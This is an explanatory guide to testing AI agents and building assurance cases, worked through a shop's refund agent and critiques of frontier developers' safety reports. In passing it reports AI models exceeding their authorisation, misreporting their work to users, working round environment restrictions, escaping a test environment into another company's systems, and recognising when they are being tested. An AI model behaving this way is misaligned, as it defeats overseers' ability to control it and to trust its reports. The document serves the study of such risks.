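*Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises 22 practices on which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed. Under these practices, a plan should also identify possible catastrophic errors and how to prevent, detect and remedy them, and specify how far the testers will rely on simulation and how they will check that it is realistic. The shop could check its simulated customers by using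 them to replay 100 past conversations and asking staff to tell the real conversations from the simulated ones. The experts' agreement isn't evidence that the practices work.

### Acceptance thresholds

An acceptance threshold is the result a system must achieve before the organisation will go ahead. The shop can set one in three ways.

A **zero-tolerance** threshold means that a single failure stops the release. Singapore AISI recommends this for failures that would be unacceptable however well the system performed overall. It says developers must fix any that appear and retest until they have resolved the problem. The shop would apply this threshold to both critical items. Passing doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. After 60 clean conversations about dangerous products, the agent could still miss the danger in up to 5% of such conversations.

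A **comparative** threshold requires the system to do at least as well as something else, such as its previous version, a similar system or the people who do the job now. This helps when nobody can say what rate would be acceptable. But comparisons can need large samples. If staff misstate the policy in 2% of conversations and the agent does so in 1%, the shop would need about 2,300 conversations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparisons with earlier versions can also let performance decline gradually. If each release may be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, a 1% error rate can double in five releases even though each one passes. The agent may also pose more risk than staff with the same error rate, because a trick that works on it may work in every conversation, while a fraudster who fools one employee has to start again with the next.

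An **absolute** threshold is a fixed rate, such as paying no more than 0.1% of improper requests. The shop can derive it from the loss it is willing to bear. At 1,000 improper requests a month, 0.1% means one wrong payment, a loss of at most £200.

The shop should set these figures before it sees the results. Suppose the agent pays three of 1,642 improper requests. The upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is then about 0.47%. Someone under pressure to launch could easily decide that the requirement had always been 0.5%.

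### A release that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. The model was due in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

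The improvement and the failure may have been connected. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Averaging the two results could have hidden the problem.

OpenAI may have used more than one kind of threshold. The Wall Street Journal compared the model with its predecessor, reporting that it was more deceptive, while Jain spoke of a "bar". Her statement gave neither the required results nor the actual ones, so it doesn't show how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the bar in advance. Even so, the company gave up a planned launch, whereas it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI will put the work into making its next models safer instead of shipping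 this one.

### The refund agent's budget

For much of its list, the shop needs only component tests or a few dozen staged conversations. Three claims require larger samples. If no failures occur, the formula for a clean run gives these numbers:

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| The agent pays at most 0.1% of improper requests | 2,995 |
| It misstates the policy in at most 1% of conversations about it | 299 |
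| It replies rudely in at most 5% of conversations | 59 |
| **Total** | **3,353** |

Suppose checking each conversation takes six minutes and the shop can spare 200 hours, enough for 2,000 tests. The policy and rudeness tests take 358 of these, which leaves 1,642 for improper requests. Staff could save 59 tests by also judging the tone of the policy conversations, but this would reduce the limit on payouts only from 0.182% to 0.176%, and those conversations would be a poor test of how the agent treats angry customers. The shop has three better options.

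**The shop can accept a weaker limit.** With 1,642 clean tests, it can claim that the agent pays at most 0.18% of improper requests. At 1,000 requests a month, the expected number of wrong payments at the limit rises from one to just under two, and the maximum cost rises from £200 to about £365. The increase is less than the shop would pay to have another 1,353 conversations checked, so the weaker limit is a sensible choice for ordinary traffic. It is a worse choice if fraudsters discover the agent, although the 0.1% limit wouldn't hold in that case either.

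**Narrowing the scope** reduces the number of requests to which a given percentage applies, but not the number of tests needed to support that percentage. If half of the improper requests concern missing parcels, the shop could send all missing-parcel claims to staff. The agent would then receive 500 improper requests a month, and 0.18% of those is 0.9. But staff would have to handle the honest claims too. With 50,000 missing-parcel conversations a month at five minutes each, they would spend more than 4,000 hours to prevent about one wrong payment. Narrowing the scope makes more sense when the excluded group is small and risky, such as orders that a customer is already disputing with the bank.

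**Ordinary code can enforce some limits.** Suppose 700 of the 1,000 improper requests conflict with the order record: the return period has ended, the shop has already refunded the order, or the order belongs to somebody else. The payment tool can check these facts and refuse to pay, even if the customer has persuaded the agent to approve the refund. The shop's claim about those requests then depends on whether the code is right, the record is accurate and the agent has no other way to send money, rather than on sampling the model's behaviour. A programmer can test the return-period check with one claim on the last day and another on the day after.

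That leaves 300 requests that need judgement, such as one from a customer who admits dropping the kettle but wants a refund anyway. The shop can use all 1,642 tests on these requests.

| Option | Improper requests that depend on the agent's judgement | Limit on the share it pays | Expected wrong payments a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 2,995 tests | 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| Accept a weaker limit | 1,000 | 0.18% | 1.8 |
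| Send missing-parcel claims to staff | 500 | 0.18% | 0.9 |
| Add checks to the payment tool | 300 | 0.18% | 0.5 |

Adding checks gives the lowest figure and needs fewer tests than the original plan. It is also the only option that still works if a fraudster finds a message that always persuades the agent, although only for requests the code can recognise. Code can introduce its own errors, such as a return period entered as 14 days instead of 30, which would make the tool reject thousands of valid claims. That error would happen every time, so a single test could find it.

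Whichever option it chooses, the shop should also work out how likely a good agent is to pass. An agent that pays 0.05% of improper requests, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to pay only about one improper request in 28,000. A plan that allows one failure and still supports the 0.1% limit needs about 4,740 tests.

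The shop must therefore decide in advance what it will do after a failure. It could fix the cause and restart the test with new conversations, since repeating the old ones might show only that the fix works on them. It shouldn't keep adding tests until the results look acceptable, because that gives a bad agent repeated chances to pass.

### Spending tests where the uncertainty is

The shop can sometimes leave the number of tests open, provided it sets the rule for stopping in advance. Suppose it wants to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share of valid claims that the agent resolves. If the agent resolves about 90% of claims for damaged goods, the shop needs roughly 138 tests of those claims. If the agent resolves about half of the claims for missing parcels, the shop needs 384. A plan that fixes 384 tests for each group would run about 246 tests on damaged-goods claims after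 the estimate was already precise enough.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free software tool that adjusts the number of tests during an evaluation. It tracks credible intervals both for repeated attempts at one task and for groups of tasks. A credible interval is the range in which the true performance probably lies, given the data and the statistical model. The model combines information across tasks while allowing for differences between them, so tasks that stop early don't distort the overall estimate.

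Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a preset target, or when more data no longer changes it. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its full planned size. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for. It records the reason for every decision to stop.

AISI tried optstop with three types of scoring and three levels of expected performance. The method saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the estimated scores. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents it as an alternative to testing every item the same number of times. Some other methods save effort by choosing only the most informative questions, but they usually require knowing the questions' difficulty in advance. Optstop can keep every question in the test.

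The savings may be smaller for expensive evaluations, where they would be most valuable. The public benchmarks that AISI names cover mathematics, science questions and writing, and are fairly cheap to repeat. Evaluators who can afford only five runs of a long agent task have few to cut, although AISI notes that saving even a few expensive runs can be worthwhile. A cautious team can first apply the tool to a finished evaluation, or run the full test and record where the tool would have stopped it.

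The shop couldn't use early stopping to support its 0.1% limit with fewer tests. After 299 clean conversations, the plausible failure rates run from zero to 1%, and the upper end of that narrow range is ten times the threshold. A good agent has to complete the whole test. Rejecting a bad one takes far fewer conversations, because under a plan that allows no failures, testing ends at the first wrong payment. An agent that pays 1% of improper requests would fail after about 100 tests on average. The shop should therefore run these tests early, before it spends money on measuring politeness. Singapore AISI similarly advises evaluators with few resources to start with a small, focused sample that can reveal problems before scaling up.

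### Reserving effort for unfamiliar failures

Critics can object that ranking failures by expected risk directs effort towards known problems. An unfamiliar failure has no history, so it gets no likelihood rating and no tests. If the shop followed its ranking strictly, it would keep improving its evidence about duplicate refunds but never look for unfamiliar failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports this objection. When earlier models met a restriction in their working environment, they stopped and returned to the user. A new model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying to find a way round it. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. A likelihood rating based on the earlier models would have been too low.

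The shop can respond by reserving part of the budget for open-ended search. If it reserves 200 of the 2,000 tests, 1,442 remain for improper requests, and the limit rises from 0.18% to 0.21%. With the checks in the payment tool, that adds less than 0.1 to the expected number of wrong payments a month. The 200 tests give the shop an 87% chance of seeing a given failure that occurs in 1 in 100 exploratory conversations, provided that the testers recognise it.

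People who didn't write the list should do the exploring, because they are less likely to share its blind spots. They should work without a script, and the shop should judge their work by the new kinds of failure they find. No formula gives the right size for the reserve, but if new kinds keep appearing, the shop has a reason to enlarge it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes a similar division among fixed tests for known risks, monitoring, and adversarial auditing, in which people stress-test a model's alignment.

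A reserve only reduces the problem. OpenAI found its new failures during monitored use, and 200 conversations with a refund agent may miss a failure that appears only after months of real traffic. The test plan therefore has to continue after release.

### What stays untested, and when to test again

Every test plan leaves things out, and the person approving the release needs to know what they are. The shop might record that it did not test conversations in Welsh, customers who return to the same claim after several weeks, or attackers who use another AI to write thousands of messages. Each entry should give the reason, any safeguard that limits the harm, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. The reason matters because a gap is much less worrying if the shop sends those customers to staff than if it simply ran out of time to test.

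The plan must also define which changes require new tests. Under the practices that CNAS summarises, military users should identify and deal with hazards again before they use a system in a new context, or when its environment changes significantly. For the shop, starting to sell concert tickets would require new tests, as would a new model, a rewritten prompt, a change to the payment tool or a serious incident. The shop should also set a date for retesting even if it hasn't noticed any changes, because its customers may have changed gradually.

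Repeating all 2,000 tests after every prompt edit would take 200 hours per edit. A faster plan is to run 150 fixed conversations after small edits and the full set after a change of model. The small set can show that an edit has badly damaged the agent, but 150 clean results support a limit no lower than about 2%. To keep claiming 0.18% after an edit, the shop would usually have to repeat the full set.

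New tests should also come from past failures. The National Academies recommend evaluating a retrained model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones, to guard against a fix that breaks something else. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into tests, and replayed some of the original situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity, then restored limited access. The company was assessing its own work on a small set of cases, but it also reports that models which improved on tests built from real incidents behaved more safely in use.

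Some results should lead to withdrawal. CDAO asks planners whether they have set clear indicators for retiring a capability. The shop could decide now to switch the agent off after two confirmed leaks of personal details, or £5,000 of wrong refunds in a week, and keep it off until someone has found the cause. Those limits are easier to agree on before the agent has replaced half of the customer-service team.

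## How an assurance case argues from results to a claim

Suppose the shop carries out its plan and the results are good. In 1,442 simulated conversations, customers made improper requests that called for judgement, and the agent paid none of them. The payment tool passed its component tests. The red team spent two weeks trying to get money out of the agent and failed. Someone now has to decide whether the agent may handle all the shop's conversations. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the results to that decision, so anyone who disagrees can point to the step they reject.

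### The parts of a case

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme called Claims–Arguments–Evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence, such as a test log, establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim. People easily leave the argument out because it seems obvious. For example, the step from "no wrong payments in 1,442 tests" to "few wrong payments in live use" relies on the argument that the tests resemble live use, and somebody has to show that they do.

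A claim also needs a context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK defence standard that defines a safety case as justifying that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one operating environment. For the refund agent, the context includes the version of the whole system, the current refund policy, the £200 limit and the monthly traffic. Assumptions are statements the case relies on without proving, such as that the order database is accurate.

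A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, might be false. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. For example, the agent paid an improper request yesterday.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps 200 of the test orders had no payment card attached, so no refund could have gone through.
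- An undercutting defeater breaks the step from the evidence to the claim. Perhaps every test customer gave up after one refusal, whereas real customers argue.

### A case for the refund agent

The shop's top claim might be "This version of the refund agent is fit to handle refund conversations with our own customers, under our current policy, at 1,000,000 conversations a month." Nobody can test "fit" directly, so the shop splits the claim into 13 branches, one for each of the 12 failure modes on its list and one for the list itself. The agent is fit if each failure is rare enough for its severity and the list is good enough.

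One branch concerns improper requests. Its claim is that the agent makes at most one wrong payment a month, on average, in response to them. The shop supports this with four smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The payment tool blocks the 700 or so improper requests a month that conflict with the order record. | Component tests of each check, and a review confirming that the agent has no other way to send money |
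| The agent pays at most 0.21% of the other 300. | 1,442 simulated conversations without a wrong payment |
| Those conversations are a fair sample of the requests that customers make. | The shop rebuilt them from nearly every such request in five months of chat records. |
| The tests would have detected a wrong payment. | The shop deleted the refund rules from a copy of the agent, and the tests caught the copy paying. |

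If all four are true, the expected number of wrong payments is at most 300 × 0.21%, or about 0.6 a month.

The 0.21% limit depends on the tests being a fair sample of requests, which is a matter of coverage. Suppose the tests left out kinds of request that make up 1% of the 300. The shop would receive three of these a month, with no evidence about how the agent handles them. The agent might wrongly pay all three, which would raise the limit from 0.6 to 3.6 wrong payments a month. Coverage of 99% would therefore be too low to support the claim.

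Taking the requests from the chat records helps, but a reviewer could still find an undercutting defeater. Staff labelled a request as improper only if they recognised it as such. If a customer's lie fooled the staff, the shop paid and filed the claim as valid, so no test includes that lie.

The shop could look for such cases by having an investigator recheck some of the claims that staff paid. Say there are 50,000 of these a month. If the investigator rechecks 500 and finds nothing wrong, the formula for a clean run gives an upper limit of 0.6% of paid claims that could still be improper. That is about 300 a month, as many as the shop already knew about. To show that fewer than one a month is improper, the investigator would have to recheck about 150,000 claims.

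The shop cannot afford enough checking to support the claim as written, so it should narrow the claim to say that the agent makes at most one wrong payment a month in response to the kinds of improper request that staff already recognise. For other kinds of improper request, the shop could try to support a weaker claim, that the agent is no easier to fool than the staff are. The person approving the release will then know that the shop has no figure for undetected lies, which they could not have learned from the test results.

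### Three arguments for advanced AI

The shop can recognize wrong refunds and count them. A company releasing a general-purpose model has to argue about catastrophes that haven't happened and users it can't foresee. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort such arguments by what prevents the harm. The model may be unable to cause it, safeguards may contain it, or the developer may be able to trust the model to behave well despite being capable of harm. A fourth kind of argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, adds that a case must state its scope and safety objectives as well as its arguments and evidence.

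The simplest argument is that a model lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* classes none of the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in AI self-improvement, the level at which OpenAI's rules would require extra protection. The evidence for such a claim consists largely of tasks that the models failed, which gives only a lower bound on what they can do. The argument also does not hold for long. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It had also rated both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level, which the GPT-5.6 models had not reached.

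Once a developer concedes that a model has a dangerous capability, it usually bases its argument on safeguards. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and argued that safeguards adapted to each model reduced those risks sufficiently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) likewise has sections on capabilities, threat models and safeguards. A developer can make this kind of argument even for a model it does not trust.

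A safeguard protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No test of the filters, however good its results, could support a claim about those exchanges, although the contractors may never have asked for anything dangerous. The same article reports that Anthropic downgraded its own February safety verdict. The eleven months must have begun by September 2025, so the defeater, the unfiltered traffic, already existed at the time of that verdict.

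Good behaviour is the hardest of the three to support, because a model that behaves well in every test may be doing so only because it detects signs of a test.

Developers also argue by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying tendencies. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm three weeks after publishing the card.

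The refund agent's case uses all three main arguments. The agent can't pay more than £200 at once because the payment tool won't send more (inability). A filter stops most messages that contain another customer's details (safeguards). For the 300 requests that need judgement, the shop relies on the agent to refuse (good behaviour). The shop needed 1,442 conversations to support the good behaviour argument, but only a handful of component tests for the £200 limit.

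### Putting the arguments in one structure

An argument about a model's capabilities can be sound and still leave out the product. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, say that safety cases for the most advanced models have mostly considered capabilities in isolation from any particular use, while older work on safety cases for AI dealt with specific products. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) joins the two in one case with four parts:

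| Part | What it covers | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Trade-offs between safety and other values, such as fairness and privacy | Whether a stricter identity check would turn away honest customers |
| AI system safety | Hazards and controls in the wider system, including human oversight | The payment tool, the £200 limit and the handover to staff |
| Purpose-specific model | Data, requirements and results for a model trained to do one job | The message filter, if the shop trained it to spot personal details |
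| General-purpose model | Dangerous capabilities, guardrails, evaluations and red teaming | Whether the rented model obeys forged instructions |

The three arguments for advanced AI mostly belong in the last row. A provider could make an excellent case about biological weapons without helping the shop argue that its refunds are correct. The ethics part matters because the shop could meet its target for wrong payments by refusing nearly everyone a refund, and a case that has to address fairness as well as safety would expose this.

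Claims in one part of an assurance case can also change those in another. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose pressure is already high, so the engineers penalise the model in training for recommending it to such a patient. A reviewer should be able to trace the clinical hazard to the training penalty and then to the test results.

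Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offer smaller building blocks. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and provide reusable templates for combining them. The argument types are demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative. The shop's calculation of 0.6 wrong payments a month is risk-based, and its claim that the agent is no easier to fool than the staff is comparative. The categories may overlap, and Lee and colleagues intend them as different ways of looking at a case.

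Lee and colleagues also provide four patterns for problems that are common with AI. One covers systems whose outputs can't be checked against known correct answers. The paper's case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, where people may never agree on which bid was best. An argument can then claim only that the AI is no worse than the process it replaces, and they point out that nobody may ever have certified that process. The shop has the same problem, because showing that its agent is as good as its staff at spotting lies helps only if the staff are good at it.

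A template can help the shop remember to include a claim about coverage, but it can't show whether the claim is true. It may even make a weak case harder to notice, because every box is filled in.

### Anthropic's case about misalignment

The most fully developed recent example is in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong forum commentary, the report is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the most formal. It is about whether a model with aims or habits that Anthropic did not intend could cause a catastrophe, and it mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a second model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

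The section makes eight claims. Six of them divide misalignment into kinds and consider how likely or harmful each kind is and, in most cases, whether something would prevent a catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Would something prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
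| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low | No separate claim |

The other two claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The case therefore combines inability, safeguards and good behaviour. It also has separate rows for undiscovered failures, which many safety cases don't. The corresponding section in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was about sabotage, and its first two claims concerned prior expectations and the alignment assessment.

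The third row deserves the closest scrutiny. If a model did have severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons for believing this. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that it is unlikely. Experience with adversarially designed training and a review of how the company trained these particular models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. None of the four supports "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion requires them to be at least partly independent.

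The alignment assessment is strong evidence only if it would have caught a badly misaligned model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the same step in Anthropic's April argument about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and called it the "reliability of the assessment". One reason to doubt that reliability is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which the company lists among the limitations of its August case.

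Later evidence makes that doubt more serious. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines their system card, which reports signs of test awareness in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An AI investigator used interpretability tools to look inside the model, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript counted only if it scored at least 6, which meant the investigator had linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

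cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It may have behaved better because it suspected a test. It may also have behaved worse, if it decided that the situation was fictional and nothing was at stake. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and running the same scenarios again. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit. The judge's scores may be wrong too, but an error there would hardly make the assessment more reliable.

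The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient resembles the shop's claim that its list of failures is good enough. No number of clean tests can support it, because the tests come from the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. Anthropic's reason is that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. That may be right, but this claim about severity needs its own evidence now that models can find and exploit serious security flaws.

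Evidence can also cover less than the claim it supports. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April and corrected it three days later to say that red-teamers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting this publicly, but the error shows how easily a writer can describe a test of one part as a test of the whole system without anyone noticing before publication.

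Passing a test is also weak support for a claim if nobody has said which result would refute it. In the biology tests of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that conclusion but says Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have changed it.

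Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model was also below the threshold for automated AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had revised its thresholds for research automation and biological weapons in August. A company may have good reasons to improve a badly worded threshold, but the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

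### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics of safety cases think this arrangement is likely to go wrong even when everyone is honest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

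The standard example is an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Its makers had finished a safety case for it about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". An independent adviser supported the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases but wanted shorter ones that people would use, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

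The shop could easily do the same. Its launch date is approaching, the agent has done well for weeks, and an employee has to fill in 13 branches by Friday. Most of the branches will end up with a sentence and a link to a spreadsheet.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires whoever prepares or reviews the case to search for defeaters, which are doubts about its claims, and to record them next to the claims they threaten. The team must then answer each defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken, changing the system or the claim, or accepting the doubt as a residual risk and recording who accepted it. Answered defeaters stay in the case so that later reviewers can see which doubts people considered. The search stops when the reviewers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

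Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that would look different if the claim were false. The 1,442 conversations meet this standard, because an agent that paid 1% of improper requests would almost certainly have paid at least one of them.

Searching for defeaters answers part of Leveson's objection, because it makes finding reasons to doubt the case part of the job. But a team that wants to launch can also write down weak defeaters and rebut them. The search works better if some of the people doing it gain nothing from a launch. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

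METR later reviewed part of the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives separate ratings for whether Anthropic supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed with each major claim. A single verdict would not show when a reviewer agrees with a conclusion but finds the argument for it poor. METR had seen some unpublished evidence through other work with Anthropic, and did not judge whether the company was right to leave it out.

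Such reviews are not yet routine. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. The report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, but a model's review of whether models like it are safe is hardly independent.

Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, with or without these remedies. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge that organisations adopt it because it seems sensible. The shop has a stronger reason to write one, because the attempt has already made it withdraw a claim it couldn't support.

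### Hazards that nobody can list

An argument that splits its top claim by failure mode covers only the failures on its list. This limitation is more serious for AI than for aircraft, because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. Developers can't prove that the list is complete, so they have to make a weaker claim in the branch of the argument about the list.

As evidence of how hard it looked for failures, the shop can show that several people built the list by different methods, that an unscripted search found few new kinds of failure, and that someone reads a random sample of live conversations every week.

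The shop can also limit the damage from failures it hasn't anticipated. Suppose the payment tool stops all refunds once the day's total is £5,000 above the usual amount. Any failure that pays out money would then cost the shop roughly £5,000 a day at most. The tool will sometimes stop on a busy day when nothing is wrong, and staff will have to restart it. The refund limit doesn't protect against leaked addresses, so the shop needs a different barrier for those, such as keeping the agent from seeing addresses.

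Anthropic takes a similar approach when it asks what would happen if an unknown misalignment existed. It concludes only that catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be prevented, and the consequences of being wrong are far worse than losing £5,000. A limit on losses can support much of the shop's argument, but when the worst case is a catastrophe, the possibility of an unlisted hazard remains a serious gap that the developer should state openly in the case.

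### Who checks the case, and when it lapses

An outside reviewer who sees only the written case can check its logic but not whether it describes the company accurately. For example, a reader of Anthropic's reports would not have known that a filter was off until the company disclosed it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work.

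There have been two trials. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not question the model involved, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of both developers have since promised to host such assessments.

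Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether the missing details affected their conclusions. A serious incident or an important change would lead to a new investigation.

Finding a defeater helps only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of advanced models. It classed 211 as identifying a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments took up 40 of the 211 in some way, but only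 one case involved binding action.

These figures probably overstate how often companies do nothing, because a response counted only if the company had published a specific fix and linked it to the finding. Quiet repairs would not appear, but they also leave outsiders unable to tell whether the company has answered the defeater. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish which recommendations they intend to adopt and report on their progress, which would give outsiders some of that information. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote both papers, favours stronger outside oversight, so a repeat of the count by a more sceptical team would be useful.

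The shop could ask its accountants, or another retailer's fraud team, to spend two days trying to defeat the case. It doesn't need reviewers based in its offices. The reviewers should be free to read the logs and talk to the staff who take over from the agent, and they should report to someone other than the manager who wants to launch the agent.

Even a case that survives this will lapse, because the provider will eventually replace the model. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements and to the versions that the evidence came from. When a new model arrives, a program could mark the 0.21% limit as unsupported and start the tests again. The claim about the payment tool would stand, because the tool hasn't changed. Staff would need about 144 hours to check 1,442 new conversations, and in the meantime the agent could go back to proposing refunds for them to approve.

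The claim can also stop being valid without any change to the system. It allows one wrong payment a month, and the shop calculated 0.6 from 300 requests that need judgement. If word spreads and such requests become more common, the same 0.21% limit will allow more wrong payments, and above about 480 requests a month the expected number at that limit exceeds one. The shop can count these requests every week and reopen the case when they approach 480 a month.

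## How several kinds of evidence combine

The shop's case cites clean results from simulated conversations, component tests and a red-team exercise. How much more convincing these are than one kind of test depends on whether a single mistake could have produced several of the clean results.

### The arithmetic of a second test

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is bad, meaning it pays too many improper requests. The shop has two tests, a set of simulated conversations and a red-team exercise. A good agent passes each test 90% of the time, and a bad one passes each 20% of the time.

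If 100 of 1,000 agents like this one are bad, 20 of the bad agents and 810 of the 900 good ones pass the simulated conversations. An agent that passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being bad, or 2.4%. If the tests are independent, the red team then passes a fifth of those 20 bad agents and nine-tenths of the 810 good ones. That leaves 4 bad agents among 733, or 0.5%.

Now suppose the tests share a common-cause flaw, one defect that makes both wrong in the same direction. For example, the same language model might grade both tests, and ten of the 100 bad agents might make wrong payments of a kind it always misses, so those ten pass both. Each test still passes 20 bad agents, so its own error rate hasn't changed, but about 11 bad agents now pass both.

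| Evidence | Bad agents left | Good agents left | Chance that the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One pass | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Two passes, independent tests | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Two passes, shared flaw | 11 | 729 | 1.5% |
| Two passes, tests that always agree | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

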